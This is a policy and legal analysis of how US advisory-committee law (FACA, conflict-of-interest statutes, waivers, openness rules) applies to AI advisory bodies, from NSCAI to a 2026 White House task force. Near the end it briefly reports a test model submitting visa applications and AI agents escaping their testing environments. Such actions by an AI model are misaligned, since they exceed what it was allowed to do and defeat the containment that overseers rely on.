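Walters thinks courts have applied the wrong test and should instead read a committee's records to decide whether its members, whoever they were, considered the main viewpoints on their subject. He argues that the word "represented" allows this because it can mean speaking for a group or setting out an idea. Under the second meaning, a committee made up entirely of people like the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader could comply if they fairly considered the arguments against regulation.

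An agency that proposes a rule has to respond to significant public comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Walters argues that a judge who can recognise a significant comment can also recognise a viewpoint that a committee should have discussed.

He concedes that some committees would raise arguments only to satisfy a judge, but says their members may still learn from those arguments and the agency would get a fuller record. He also accepts that a committee with no variety could pass his test. He replies that courts already allow such committees, and that the easiest way to get a wide range of arguments into the record is to appoint people who believe them. That last point is persuasive, though it depends on judges being strict enough to worry an agency.

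He is too confident that even very unbalanced committees will be aware of most angles on an issue. Members who share an outlook can all miss the same question, and a judge reading their minutes may miss it too.

Review of this kind also raises a new form of Silberman's problem, because someone must decide which viewpoints are important enough to require discussion. People would disagree, for example, about whether a council on frontier AI has to consider a halt to training larger models. When an agency writes a regulation, outsiders file comments, which give the judge a list of objections to check. An advisory committee would need a comparable list, perhaps drawn from written statements that critics send it. Walters counts it as an advantage that this kind of review comes earlier than a challenge to a finished regulation, but the review still has to wait until the committee has done some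 work. Officials may have acted on the advice by then.

### A council with twelve executives

Suppose the secretary of commerce appoints a council of 13 to recommend whether the government should require safety tests for frontier AI. Twelve members run companies that build AI models or supply the companies that do, and the thirteenth is a university physicist. (The president's science council had the same proportions in 2026.) The charter calls for "expertise in AI and diverse perspectives." A nurses' union whose members use AI diagnostic tools asks for a seat, gets no answer and sues.

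A judge who agreed with Silberman would dismiss the case at once, and the Ninth Circuit probably would too, because "diverse perspectives" gives a court little basis for deciding whether to add a nurse. A judge who followed Friedman's approach might hear the union's claim if all 13 members came from industry, but the lone physicist could be enough to defeat it.

The Fifth Circuit would hear the union's challenge. An argument about missing expertise would probably fail because the executives know how AI models work. The union would have a stronger case if it showed that all twelve executives had publicly opposed compulsory tests. It could also use the court's diesel ruling in its favour. The court excused the absence of mine managers in that case because the board was only reviewing science, whereas this council is choosing a policy. Even so, the secretary is more likely to win because the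 court tends to defer to agencies.

The union would have its best chance in the First Circuit, especially if the secretary had picked all the members in a week without inviting nominations. But the vaccine ruling was based on a lack of expertise, and this council has plenty. A more specific charter would help the union far more than a sympathetic judge. If the charter required members from labour organisations, as the law behind the National AI Advisory Committee requires members from civil society, the union could show that a required seat was unfilled.

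Under Walters's test, the union would have to wait for the council's records to see what the twelve executives had talked about. It would lose if they had spent a day seriously discussing what happens when a diagnostic tool fails, and it might win if they had never mentioned patients.

The union must also show standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles it to sue. Some courts hold that people with a direct interest in a committee's purpose suffer such an injury when an agency ignores the balance requirement. The nurses could plausibly meet that test, and so could an AI developer that the secretary had left out. A campaign group would probably fail it if its only complaint was that it now had to put more effort into lobbying.

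Other courts require plaintiffs to show a more direct harm. Tobacco companies sued over a federal committee on tobacco products because some members had worked for makers of anti-smoking drugs or testified against cigarette firms. The D.C. Circuit threw the case out in 2016, holding that the harm the companies feared was too remote. The union would face the same difficulty, because an AI council's advice has no effect until someone adopts it. The vaccine plaintiffs had a stronger case. Federal law requires insurers to cover vaccines that the vaccine committee recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendation, so the committee's votes can affect what doctors and patients pay.

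The union's suit would also be harder if the president had chosen the council, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. The union would have to sue whichever department ran the council, and a court might doubt that it could undo the president's appointments through a suit against the department.

If the union won anyway, the court could tell the secretary to make a good-faith effort to appoint someone suitable, as the judge did in the forest products case. It could also suspend appointments. The government's preferred method, removing only the surplus members, would be awkward here because a judge would have to remove eleven of the twelve executives to bring them down to half the membership, leaving a council of two. Reaching the same balance while keeping all twelve would take eleven new outsiders. Murphy refused to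 choose among members because he would in effect have been selecting the committee by veto, and he suspended every appointment the plaintiffs had challenged.

If the council had already reported, a court could bar the department from relying on its work, as a federal judge in Montana did with another committee in 2019. Bates chose a milder remedy for the law enforcement commission, letting the Justice Department publish the report with a notice that the commission had broken the law. Neither order would stop the secretary from consulting the same twelve executives individually.

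## Conflict-of-interest rules for outside advisers

Before an advisory council first meets, the agency appoints each member as either a special government employee or a representative. That choice mostly determines whether members may advise on matters that affect their own finances. A court ruling that let twelve AI executives stay on a council would not settle that question for each of them.

A special government employee gives the government her own judgment and serves for at most 130 days a year, while a representative speaks for an outside group, such as chip makers or farm workers. The Office of Government Ethics told agencies in *Appointment to Advisory Committee as “Representative” versus SGE* (2003) that many federal ethics laws cover special government employees on committees but not representatives.

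Exempting representatives from conflict-of-interest rules makes some sense. A union's representative isn't supposed to be neutral about wages, and she couldn't do her job if she had to recuse herself whenever they came up. FACA instead requires balanced membership, so that employers are represented too. But many judges refuse to enforce the balance requirement, so an agency that fills a committee with executives serving as representatives may face little legal risk under either rule.

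### The criminal statute

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part in certain government matters when they have a financial interest in the outcome. Violations carry up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

Suppose an adviser owns $5 million of shares in a listed chip designer and sits on a federal AI committee as a special government employee. To convict her, prosecutors would have to show that the conflict-of-interest statute covers her, which is easy because Congress named special government employees in the text. The statute applies even if she is unpaid.

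They would also have to show that she took part "personally and substantially." The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* lists making a recommendation and "the rendering of advice" as ways of taking part, so she can't defend herself by saying that her committee makes no decisions. Drafting a paragraph of the committee's report would meet the standard, but sitting quietly through a briefing probably would not.

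An adviser's financial interests under the statute include her own shares and those of her spouse and minor children, but not those of her adult children. They also include the interests of any general partner, of any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee or employee, and of any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. A chief executive who had sold every share would therefore still have a conflict, because her company's interests count as hers. An adviser must also know about the interest to break the law, so shares that a blind trust bought without telling her would not make her guilty.

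The matter must be able to affect that financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires the effect to be "direct and predictable," so a long chain of speculation about a share price is not enough. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant.

The last element matters most for policy commissions. The statute applies only to a "particular matter," which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as one focused on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A contract or licence application is a particular matter because it involves specific parties. A rule for all chip makers is also a particular matter, but one "of general applicability," because it covers a class without naming anyone. Policy that affects a large and diverse group is not a particular matter.

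The regulations illustrate this with health care. The statute does not cover a bill for broad health care reform, because the bill would affect everyone in the country. It covers a regulation that carries out one section of that bill by limiting what companies can charge for prescription drugs, because the regulation focuses on drug companies.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to exempt some broad policy work. Nearly every official has a mortgage, a pension or a tax bill, and if those counted as conflicts, nobody could work on economic policy. But much of an AI commission's work is also broad policy, so someone with AI investments can take part in it without a waiver. This is relevant to Eric Schmidt, who invested in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

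The statute probably covers more AI advice than that suggests. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so they are almost certainly a discrete class, and a recommendation to license them would be a particular matter. A committee that wants to avoid conflict questions therefore has a reason to write vaguely. A recommendation to "strengthen the nation's computing capacity" raises fewer of these questions than one to "subsidise chip factories," even if every member has chip factories in mind.

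Advisers must also follow general standards of conduct. One standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) is that employees "shall not use public office for private gain," with no exception for broad policy. This is a much weaker constraint in practice, because an adviser who recommends more spending on chips can nearly always say sincerely that the country needs more chips.

### Exemptions and waivers

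An adviser with a conflict does not always have to stand aside. Some exemptions apply automatically. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their size. Small holdings of listed shares are also exempt, for example up to $15,000 in the parties to a contract or up to $25,000 in any one company that a general rule would affect.

Another exemption, only for special government employees on FACA committees, lets them take part in particular matters of general applicability even when their employer has a stake. In the regulations' example, a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may help a committee write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect her employer in the same way as every other developer.

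This exemption does not cover interests that come from owning stock in the employer, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*. The exemption also requires a real employment relationship, so some consultants can't use it, and it does not apply if the matter would have a "special or distinct effect" on the adviser or her employer. An export rule might have such an effect if it set a speed limit that only one company's chips exceed.

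The exclusion of shares matters a great deal in the AI industry because companies pay senior staff largely in stock. A policy manager with a salary and no shares could advise on a rule for all AI developers, but a founder who owns shares in the same company would need a waiver. The manager still has a personal interest in the rule, since she might lose a bonus or her job if it is strict.

Advisers whom the exemptions don't cover need a written waiver from the official who appointed them before they take part. There are two kinds of waiver, with quite different tests.

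Any executive branch employee can seek a waiver under section 208(b)(1). The official who grants it has to find that the employee's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her work. The official considers what the holding is worth, how large it is compared with her other assets, how much discretion she would have and how sensitive the matter is. Comparing the holding with her other assets favours the very rich. Shares worth $5 million are half of a $10 million fortune but a thousandth of a $5 billion one, so the billionaire has a far better case for a waiver.

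A waiver under section 208(b)(3) is only for special government employees on FACA committees, and the adviser's financial interest doesn't have to be small. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* requires the official granting it to review the adviser's financial disclosure report and certify that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The waiver should also describe the interest, the matters it covers and any limits on what she may do.

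When deciding whether to grant a waiver, officials consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified who has no such interest. This is sensible for most subjects, but few people outside the leading frontier AI companies know how the newest systems work, so officials can most easily justify waivers for the people with the most at stake.

Agencies consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable before granting either kind of waiver, but the office has no veto. The public can request copies of waivers after they are granted. The official who decides whether an adviser's conflict is tolerable is usually the one who wanted her on the committee. Congress has set tighter limits on waivers at the Food and Drug Administration, but they don't apply to AI committees generally.

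### An adviser with $5 million of chip shares

Three cases show what the adviser with $5 million of shares may do. In the first, her committee must recommend which of two companies should supply a government supercomputer, and hers is one of them. (Advisory committees seldom deal with contract awards, but agencies sometimes ask individual advisers about them.) The choice is a particular matter with specific parties, and the result is directly connected to the value of her shares, so she has to stand aside unless she gets a waiver.

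In the second case, the committee considers a rule against exporting chips above a certain speed to China. The rule names no company, but chip makers are a discrete class and the rule would predictably affect their sales. The committee exemption doesn't cover her because her interest comes from shares, and her $5 million holding is two hundred times the limit for small holdings. She again needs a waiver or has to stand aside.

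In the third case, the committee drafts a national AI strategy that covers schools, research, jobs and defence. She may take part without a waiver because the strategy is not a particular matter. If one chapter proposes tax credits for chip designers, she should stand aside from that chapter but can still work on the others.

The results would be different for other members:

| Matter | Adviser with $5 million of chip shares | Salaried employee of the chip company who owns no shares | Representative of chip makers |
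|---|---|---|---|
| Contract award to the company | Stands aside or gets a waiver | Stands aside or gets a waiver | Section 208 does not apply |
| Export rule for chips | Stands aside or gets a waiver | May take part if the rule affects her employer only as part of the class | Section 208 does not apply |
| National AI strategy | May take part | May take part | Section 208 does not apply |

The law is strictest about the supercomputer, from which she probably has the least to gain. Suppose the chip designer is worth $2 trillion and would make a profit of $100 million on the supercomputer. She owns one 400,000th of the company, so her share would be $250. If the national strategy led investors to expect heavy government spending on AI, and the shares rose by 5%, she would gain $250,000.

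One defense of the statute is that a contract award has a fairly certain effect, whereas nobody can predict what a strategy will do to a share price. An adviser who steers a contract to her own company also harms a rival and damages trust in government buying, even if she makes little from it. But if the worry is that money will affect an adviser's judgment, a gain of $250,000 is more worrying than one of $250.

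### Who sees the disclosure forms

Ethics officials need to know what an adviser owns to spot a conflict, so most special government employees on committees file a confidential disclosure form before they give any advice. The agency's ethics officials read it, but the public can't get a copy. Advisers list their assets on the standard version but not what they are worth, so an official who sees a chip company on the list has to ask how much of it the adviser owns.

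Senior officials instead file a public form, which gives values in broad bands and is available to anyone on request. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021) exempts anyone whom the agency expects to work sixty days or less in a year from filing publicly. The public filing requirement also depends on a pay threshold for the post, and committee members rarely meet both conditions for having to file. Representatives file neither form.

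Outsiders can learn a lot from the public disclosure forms. *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026) published nearly 3,200 disclosure records covering more than 1,500 Trump appointees. It reported, for example, that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department owned at least $159,000 in crypto assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies. Even these forms have gaps, since at least a dozen officials declined to identify former clients.

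Reporters can't do this for an adviser who files confidentially, even a very powerful one. In May 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked the White House for the disclosure form of Elon Musk, then a special government employee whose companies depended on federal money, and for any written decision that his conflicts were too small to matter. The administration had published neither, and according to their letter it had left Musk to manage his own conflicts.

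### Members in the wrong category

An agency can avoid both financial disclosure forms and conflict-of-interest waivers by classifying its committee members as representatives. In April 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how agencies appointed members to the roughly 950 advisory committees then operating. GAO found that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all members as representatives, even when the agencies wanted them to give advice on behalf of the government. The agencies should have appointed those members as special government employees and reviewed them for conflicts of interest.

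GAO partly blamed unclear guidance from 1982. A representative is supposed to speak for a "recognizable group of persons," but agencies had been treating fields of knowledge as groups. Unlike a grain growers' association, a field such as biology has no members or interests for someone to represent. GAO recommended guidance saying that a class of expertise generally doesn't qualify, and the Office of Government Ethics issued it in July 2004.

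In April 2008, GAO testified that appointment data indicated some agencies might still be using representatives inappropriately, even after the new guidance. GAO had also found that agencies were skipping the check that would have identified conflicts or a lack of balance, but it had not judged whether particular committees had either problem. Neither finding therefore shows that any committee gave bad advice.

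*Twisted Advice* (Stade, 2009), a report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group, looked more closely at the departments of Agriculture, Energy and Interior. It compared what committees' charters specified with the members the departments had appointed and how the departments had classified them. At Interior, 17 of 78 committees had "representatives" of areas such as academia, biology or aquatic species, as did 2 of 27 at Agriculture.

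Stade also found that several scientific committees had kept the same members and merely relabelled them as special government employees, perhaps in response to GAO. This would have been an improvement if agencies had also reviewed the members' interests and issued waivers where necessary, but she reported that many scientific committees had no waivers on file to justify appointing members with conflicts.

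One of her examples is the National Organic Standards Board, which advises on what farmers and food companies may use in organic products. The Agriculture Department appointed Katrina Heinze, who worked for the food company General Mills, to represent consumers and the public interest. She resigned that seat after consumer groups objected, and the department later appointed her to represent scientists. The next consumer representative worked for a 4,000-acre farm that sold mostly to food processors, and had also worked for General Mills.

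Other examples are less convincing. Stade criticised the organic board for having representatives of farmers, retailers and other groups when its work was scientific, but Congress had reserved seats for those groups. A committee on wind turbines and wildlife had 20 members, including two lawyers for the wind industry, five people from wind energy companies and five from environmental organisations. Only one member was a special government employee. A conservationist complained that the industry members' votes would override environmental concerns, but they held only seven seats and could not outvote the other members on their own.

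Stade also tended to assume a violation whenever a member had a conflict and no waiver. Some of those members may not have needed a waiver, because their committee gave only broad advice or an exemption applied. Her evidence, which dates from 2009, is good enough to show that three departments handled the categories carelessly, but it is much weaker on how often this let industry decide the advice.

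She went further than GAO and wanted Congress to bar special government employees with conflict waivers from voting on recommendations. Committees could still draw on these experts' knowledge, though an expert who can speak and draft for a year may be able to shape the recommendations without a vote.

### David Sacks's waivers

The best-documented recent waivers went to David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump chose in December 2024 to guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, and he remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House made him a special government employee. The order that re-established PCAST also gave a seat to whoever held his post (Federal Register, 2025).

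David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the first waiver on 5 March 2025. It waived any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," according to The Lever, which quoted the document. The waiver let Sacks advise on rules for crypto companies as a class, but not work on a contract or an investigation involving a company he had invested in.

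The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went through Warrington's reasoning. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. He kept stakes in private crypto companies that were hard to sell and made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Warrington accepted that Sacks might affect the value of his own investments but concluded, under section 208(b)(1), that they were too small a part of his wealth to be likely to affect his work. Because Sacks kept these stakes, Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the crypto exchange Gemini, overstated the case when he wrote that Sacks would not share in "any of the economic upside" (quoted in Weiss, 2025).

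If Sacks had investments worth $1 billion, the small percentage he still held in crypto could have been worth almost $38 million. Warren pointed out that the public couldn't check the figures because the White House had not released his disclosure form. She also asked what the Office of Government Ethics had advised. The president had fired the office's director a month before the waiver, and Warrington had written that the decision was ultimately for the White House.

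The White House posted a second memo, covering AI, in June 2025. Citing the memo, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies that build large AI models or run huge data centres, such as xAI and Meta. The waiver let him keep advising on AI policy while he and Craft Ventures still held many other technology investments.

A *New York Times* investigation in late 2025 found that David Sacks had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, a statement by the campaign group Public Citizen calling on him to resign. The newspaper concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025).

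The number 449 is less informative than it looks, because by 2025 many software companies used AI or advertised that they did, and a count of stakes doesn't measure their value. Selling the stakes in Meta and xAI removed some of the most obvious conflicts. But a venture capitalist makes most of his money from the few small companies that become large, so he could have a strong interest in policies that help AI start-ups in general without knowing which of his stakes will pay off.

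In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments.

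The first part of that reply is reasonable, since he did give up future profits on what he sold. The second part is harder to accept, because a waiver is necessary only when there is a conflict, and the crypto memo described a consultation with the ethics office rather than a decision by it.

The dispute was sharpest over state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had helped to shape, telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that burdened the AI industry. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. It is debatable whether Sacks needed a waiver to work on the order. Its focus on rules for AI suggests a discrete class, but state AI laws also affect employers, insurers and political campaigns, so a government lawyer could argue that the policy was too broad for section 208 to apply.

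Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the order, was less concerned about Sacks's financial interests. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR. He complained that Sacks cared about the industry's growth and ignored its risks, an objection that a waiver or sale of shares would not address.

Sacks's critics also doubted that he was really a temporary adviser. Special government employees get looser rules because they work no more than 130 days in any 365, and Senator Warren's office (2025) stressed that any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit. There are about 260 working days in a year, so his plan to spend half his time in Washington would have used up all 130 days. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, complained that such advisers count their own days and that there is no mechanism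 for removing them when they exceed the limit.

According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), Sacks gave up the post in March 2026, after more than a year, because his 130 days had run out. If he co-chairs PCAST as a special government employee, the White House can now use the committee waiver for him, which would only require it to certify that the council's need for him outweighs the potential for a conflict. It would no longer have to find that his investments are insubstantial.

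## Open meetings, public records and the bodies exempt from them

Most advisers' financial disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders usually have to judge a committee by its meetings and papers, most of which FACA makes public. Before it can meet, a committee must file a charter stating its purpose, the official it reports to and its expected cost. The agency must then announce each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, normally at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend or submit a written statement.

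The public can also read the committee's papers, including agendas, drafts and studies that outsiders prepared for it. The minutes must record who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit held that, where practicable, agencies should release papers by the day of the meeting without waiting for a formal request. People who request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to government records, can wait months or years.

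Open meetings and records are more useful when committee members stand to gain from the committee's advice. Suppose one member runs a company that rents out computing power. The committee's March draft recommends that the government build its own data centre, but the June draft recommends renting computing power instead. If both drafts and the minutes are public, readers can at least check the committee's reasons for the change, and a rival company or a sceptical engineer can object before the recommendation is final.

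Openness also has drawbacks. People speak less frankly in front of reporters, and a company may not want to describe a weakness in its model if competitors can read about it. Members can also settle a question by telephone before a public meeting and then hold the discussion there only for show.

### EPIC's lawsuit against NSCAI

Congress created NSCAI in August 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In its first year, it held dozens of full and working group meetings and received more than 100 briefings, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued the commission. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without announcing the meetings in the *Federal Register* or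 letting the public in.

In February 2019, EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records and access to its meetings. It made a similar request to the commission in September. Neither complied, so EPIC sued on 27 September. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington denied its request for a preliminary injunction.

On 3 December 2019 McFadden ruled that the commission had to comply with FOIA. The government had first argued that FOIA didn't cover the commission because it wasn't an "agency." This was a reasonable argument, since the commission could only make recommendations, and courts had already held that FOIA didn't cover some presidential advisers with no independent authority. But Congress had described the commission as an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and FOIA's definition of an agency includes establishments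 in that branch.

After losing on FOIA, the government argued that the commission couldn't be both an agency under that law and an advisory committee under FACA. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020, calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting." A body covered by both laws has to hand over existing records on request and publish new ones as it works. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records on a rolling basis.

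By then the commission was almost 22 months old and had published an interim report, and its members had already chosen their main subjects. It approved its final report nine months later, so the public could watch less than half of its work.

EPIC used the new access to argue for binding limits on the use of AI, but the final report did not propose any. Secrecy may have had little to do with this omission, since the members heard EPIC's case and may have disagreed with it.

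### What the commission's papers showed

The commission released its records in monthly batches from January 2020, starting with 105 pages. The April batch gave outsiders their first view of the working groups. In November 2020 the commission released emails from Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. It later released emails from Schmidt and from Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business.

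EPIC's history lists these emails but doesn't point to any in which a member asked for something that would help their company. EPIC had good reason to publicise such a message, so there was probably no obvious scandal in what the commission released. This is much weaker evidence about influence in general, because an executive who wants the government to buy more cloud computing can argue for it aloud in a meeting, and may sincerely believe the argument.

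The papers reveal more about who briefed the commission. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for EPIC, describes two presentations from outside groups. One portrayed AI policy as a direct competition with China and argued that the US was adopting AI too slowly. The other recommended combining psychology and AI, for example in video interviews and behaviour tracking. According to EPIC's history, this second presentation endorsed job-screening tools like HireVue, a commercial product. Winters says that such presentations informed some of the commission's report, but he doesn't connect either one to a particular recommendation.

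Redactions hid some of the details most useful for judging commercial influence. In one email exchange about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's main privacy law, the commission blacked out the correspondents' names, so readers couldn't tell whether they were staff, outside experts or members whose companies had to obey that law. The commission also withheld all of Schmidt's financial disclosure form. The public learned only that it was 38 pages long, far longer than the other members' forms.

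### Working groups, individual advice and closed sessions

A committee that FACA clearly covers can still do much of its work in private, because the openness rules generally don't apply to working groups that report to a parent committee rather than directly to the government. President Reagan's private-sector survey of federal costs was organised this way. About 160 executives sat on its main committee, and 36 task forces did the research and drafted reports. An anti-hunger group sued to open the task forces, but in 1983 the courts in Washington held that FACA didn't cover them because they advised the main committee and not the president.

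Under federal rules, a working group must still meet in public if its parent committee is going to adopt its advice without further deliberation. But the parent committee can satisfy the rule with a fairly short discussion. If engineers from three AI developers spent six months drafting a safety standard and the full committee debated it for an afternoon, the public would see only that debate.

Officials can also keep a group outside FACA by asking its members for their separate opinions, as long as they don't ask the members to agree on anything. Trump's Strategic and Policy Forum, a group of business leaders that included Elon Musk and IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was set up on this basis. The announcement in December 2016 said that members would give the president their "individual views." In practice, it is hard to tell a set of similar opinions from a group recommendation.

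An agency head can close all or part of an advisory committee meeting by giving written reasons, on grounds that include classified information and trade secrets. The Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense, regularly closes entire meetings because members discuss classified matters. The agency still has to announce a closed meeting, and the committee has to publish a yearly summary of what it did.

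Closed sessions will often be justified when an advisory committee discusses frontier AI. A method of getting a model to help with a cyberattack, for example, may be both a security risk and a company's secret. But much of the committee's work needs no secrecy, such as deciding whether developers should pay for outside audits. FACA lets an agency close the discussion of the attack method and leave the discussion of audits open.

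### The AI Safety and Security Board

FACA does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and other statutes add more exemptions. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, for example, lets the secretary of homeland security exempt a committee by publishing a notice of its purpose and members.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to create the AI Safety and Security Board under section 871. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced its 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, ten of them in technology: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Adobe and Cisco. The other three companies were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. The remaining nine members included civil rights leaders, the computer scientist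 Fei-Fei Li, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

The exemption released the board from the duty to balance its membership as well as from the openness rules, so no one could have sued under FACA on the grounds that it had too many technology executives. Conflict-of-interest law still covers special government employees on exempt committees, although section 871 makes them eligible for the more generous committee waiver.

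Some secrecy was justified, because the board advised on protecting power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure from attacks and failures involving AI, and its members might need to discuss a grid's weak points. But the department could have closed those sessions under FACA and held the others in public.

In November 2024 the department published the only framework to come out of the board's work, *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The voluntary framework divides responsibility among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Under it, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators should monitor how AI systems perform in use.

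Commercial interests conflict over this kind of division. If a model gives a power company bad advice, the developer would prefer the operator to be responsible for checking it, and the operator would prefer a model that had passed stricter tests. The board's members included technology companies, an airline and an oil company, so both sides were represented. The final division may well be sensible, but without minutes and drafts, outsiders can't tell which duties the developers accepted readily and which they persuaded the others to drop.

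The board lasted less than nine months. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo dated the same day. Exempt boards leave a thin public record, so historians of this one have only the framework, the list of members and any accounts the participants choose to give.

### When officials meet companies

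FACA also exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The leading case concerns the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney ran in 2001. Its formal members were all officials, but the environmental group Sierra Club and the conservative legal group Judicial Watch argued that energy executives had taken part so heavily that they were members in practice. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or, in a group that works by consensus, a veto.

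The court had a good reason to keep the test narrow, since officials talk to outsiders constantly and a looser rule could turn any busy task force into an advisory committee. But under this test, an executive can attend every meeting and suggest half the text without bringing the group under FACA.

This precedent matters for the White House AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. The task force grew out of a voluntary accord that he signed on 29 September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The one-page document had no penalties or timetable. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined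 to sign.

Trump announced the task force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The task force's leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Stan points out that the task force has no statutory authority or budget of its own.

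Trump said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Kupor planned to seek views first from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, while the task force stayed in close touch with AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Clayton had already said that the task force would prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). His statement doesn't commit it to any particular policy, but it is unusual to announce such an aim before studying the risks.

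The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. At the same meeting it commissioned PCAST's report on AI risk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. According to the White House, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

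### The December deadlines

On 3 December task force officials met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

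These commitments are more specific than the accord, but they remain voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a two-year audit.

An administration official gave the deadlines to a reporter at Semafor, and the White House published them that evening on one of its X accounts. The public therefore knows what the companies promised, which is more than it knew about many of NSCAI's early meetings. FACA minutes might also have shown whether officials had asked for earlier dates, whether any company resisted the audits, and why the board reviews are only an aim, none of which is clear from the statement.

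The statement also addressed fears, raised by AI companies' recent discoveries, about the encryption that protects banks and private messages. Officials and the six companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." That may be correct, but the companies had a strong interest in a calming statement, and readers can't judge the assessment without the evidence behind it.

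Ferguson's position is another reason to want a record. His commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, and he attended both the signing of the accord and the December meeting. A regulator can properly meet companies he is investigating, but minutes would help him show that the talks about the accord did not affect the investigation.

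### Does FACA cover the task force?

It is unclear whether FACA applies to the Super Intelligence Force. The act covers groups that a president sets up to get advice or recommendations, and the 120-day report seems to be advice of that kind. Coordinating agencies and collecting incident reports are ordinary government work, not advice. A court would probably have to decide whether advice was the task force's main job or a small part of it.

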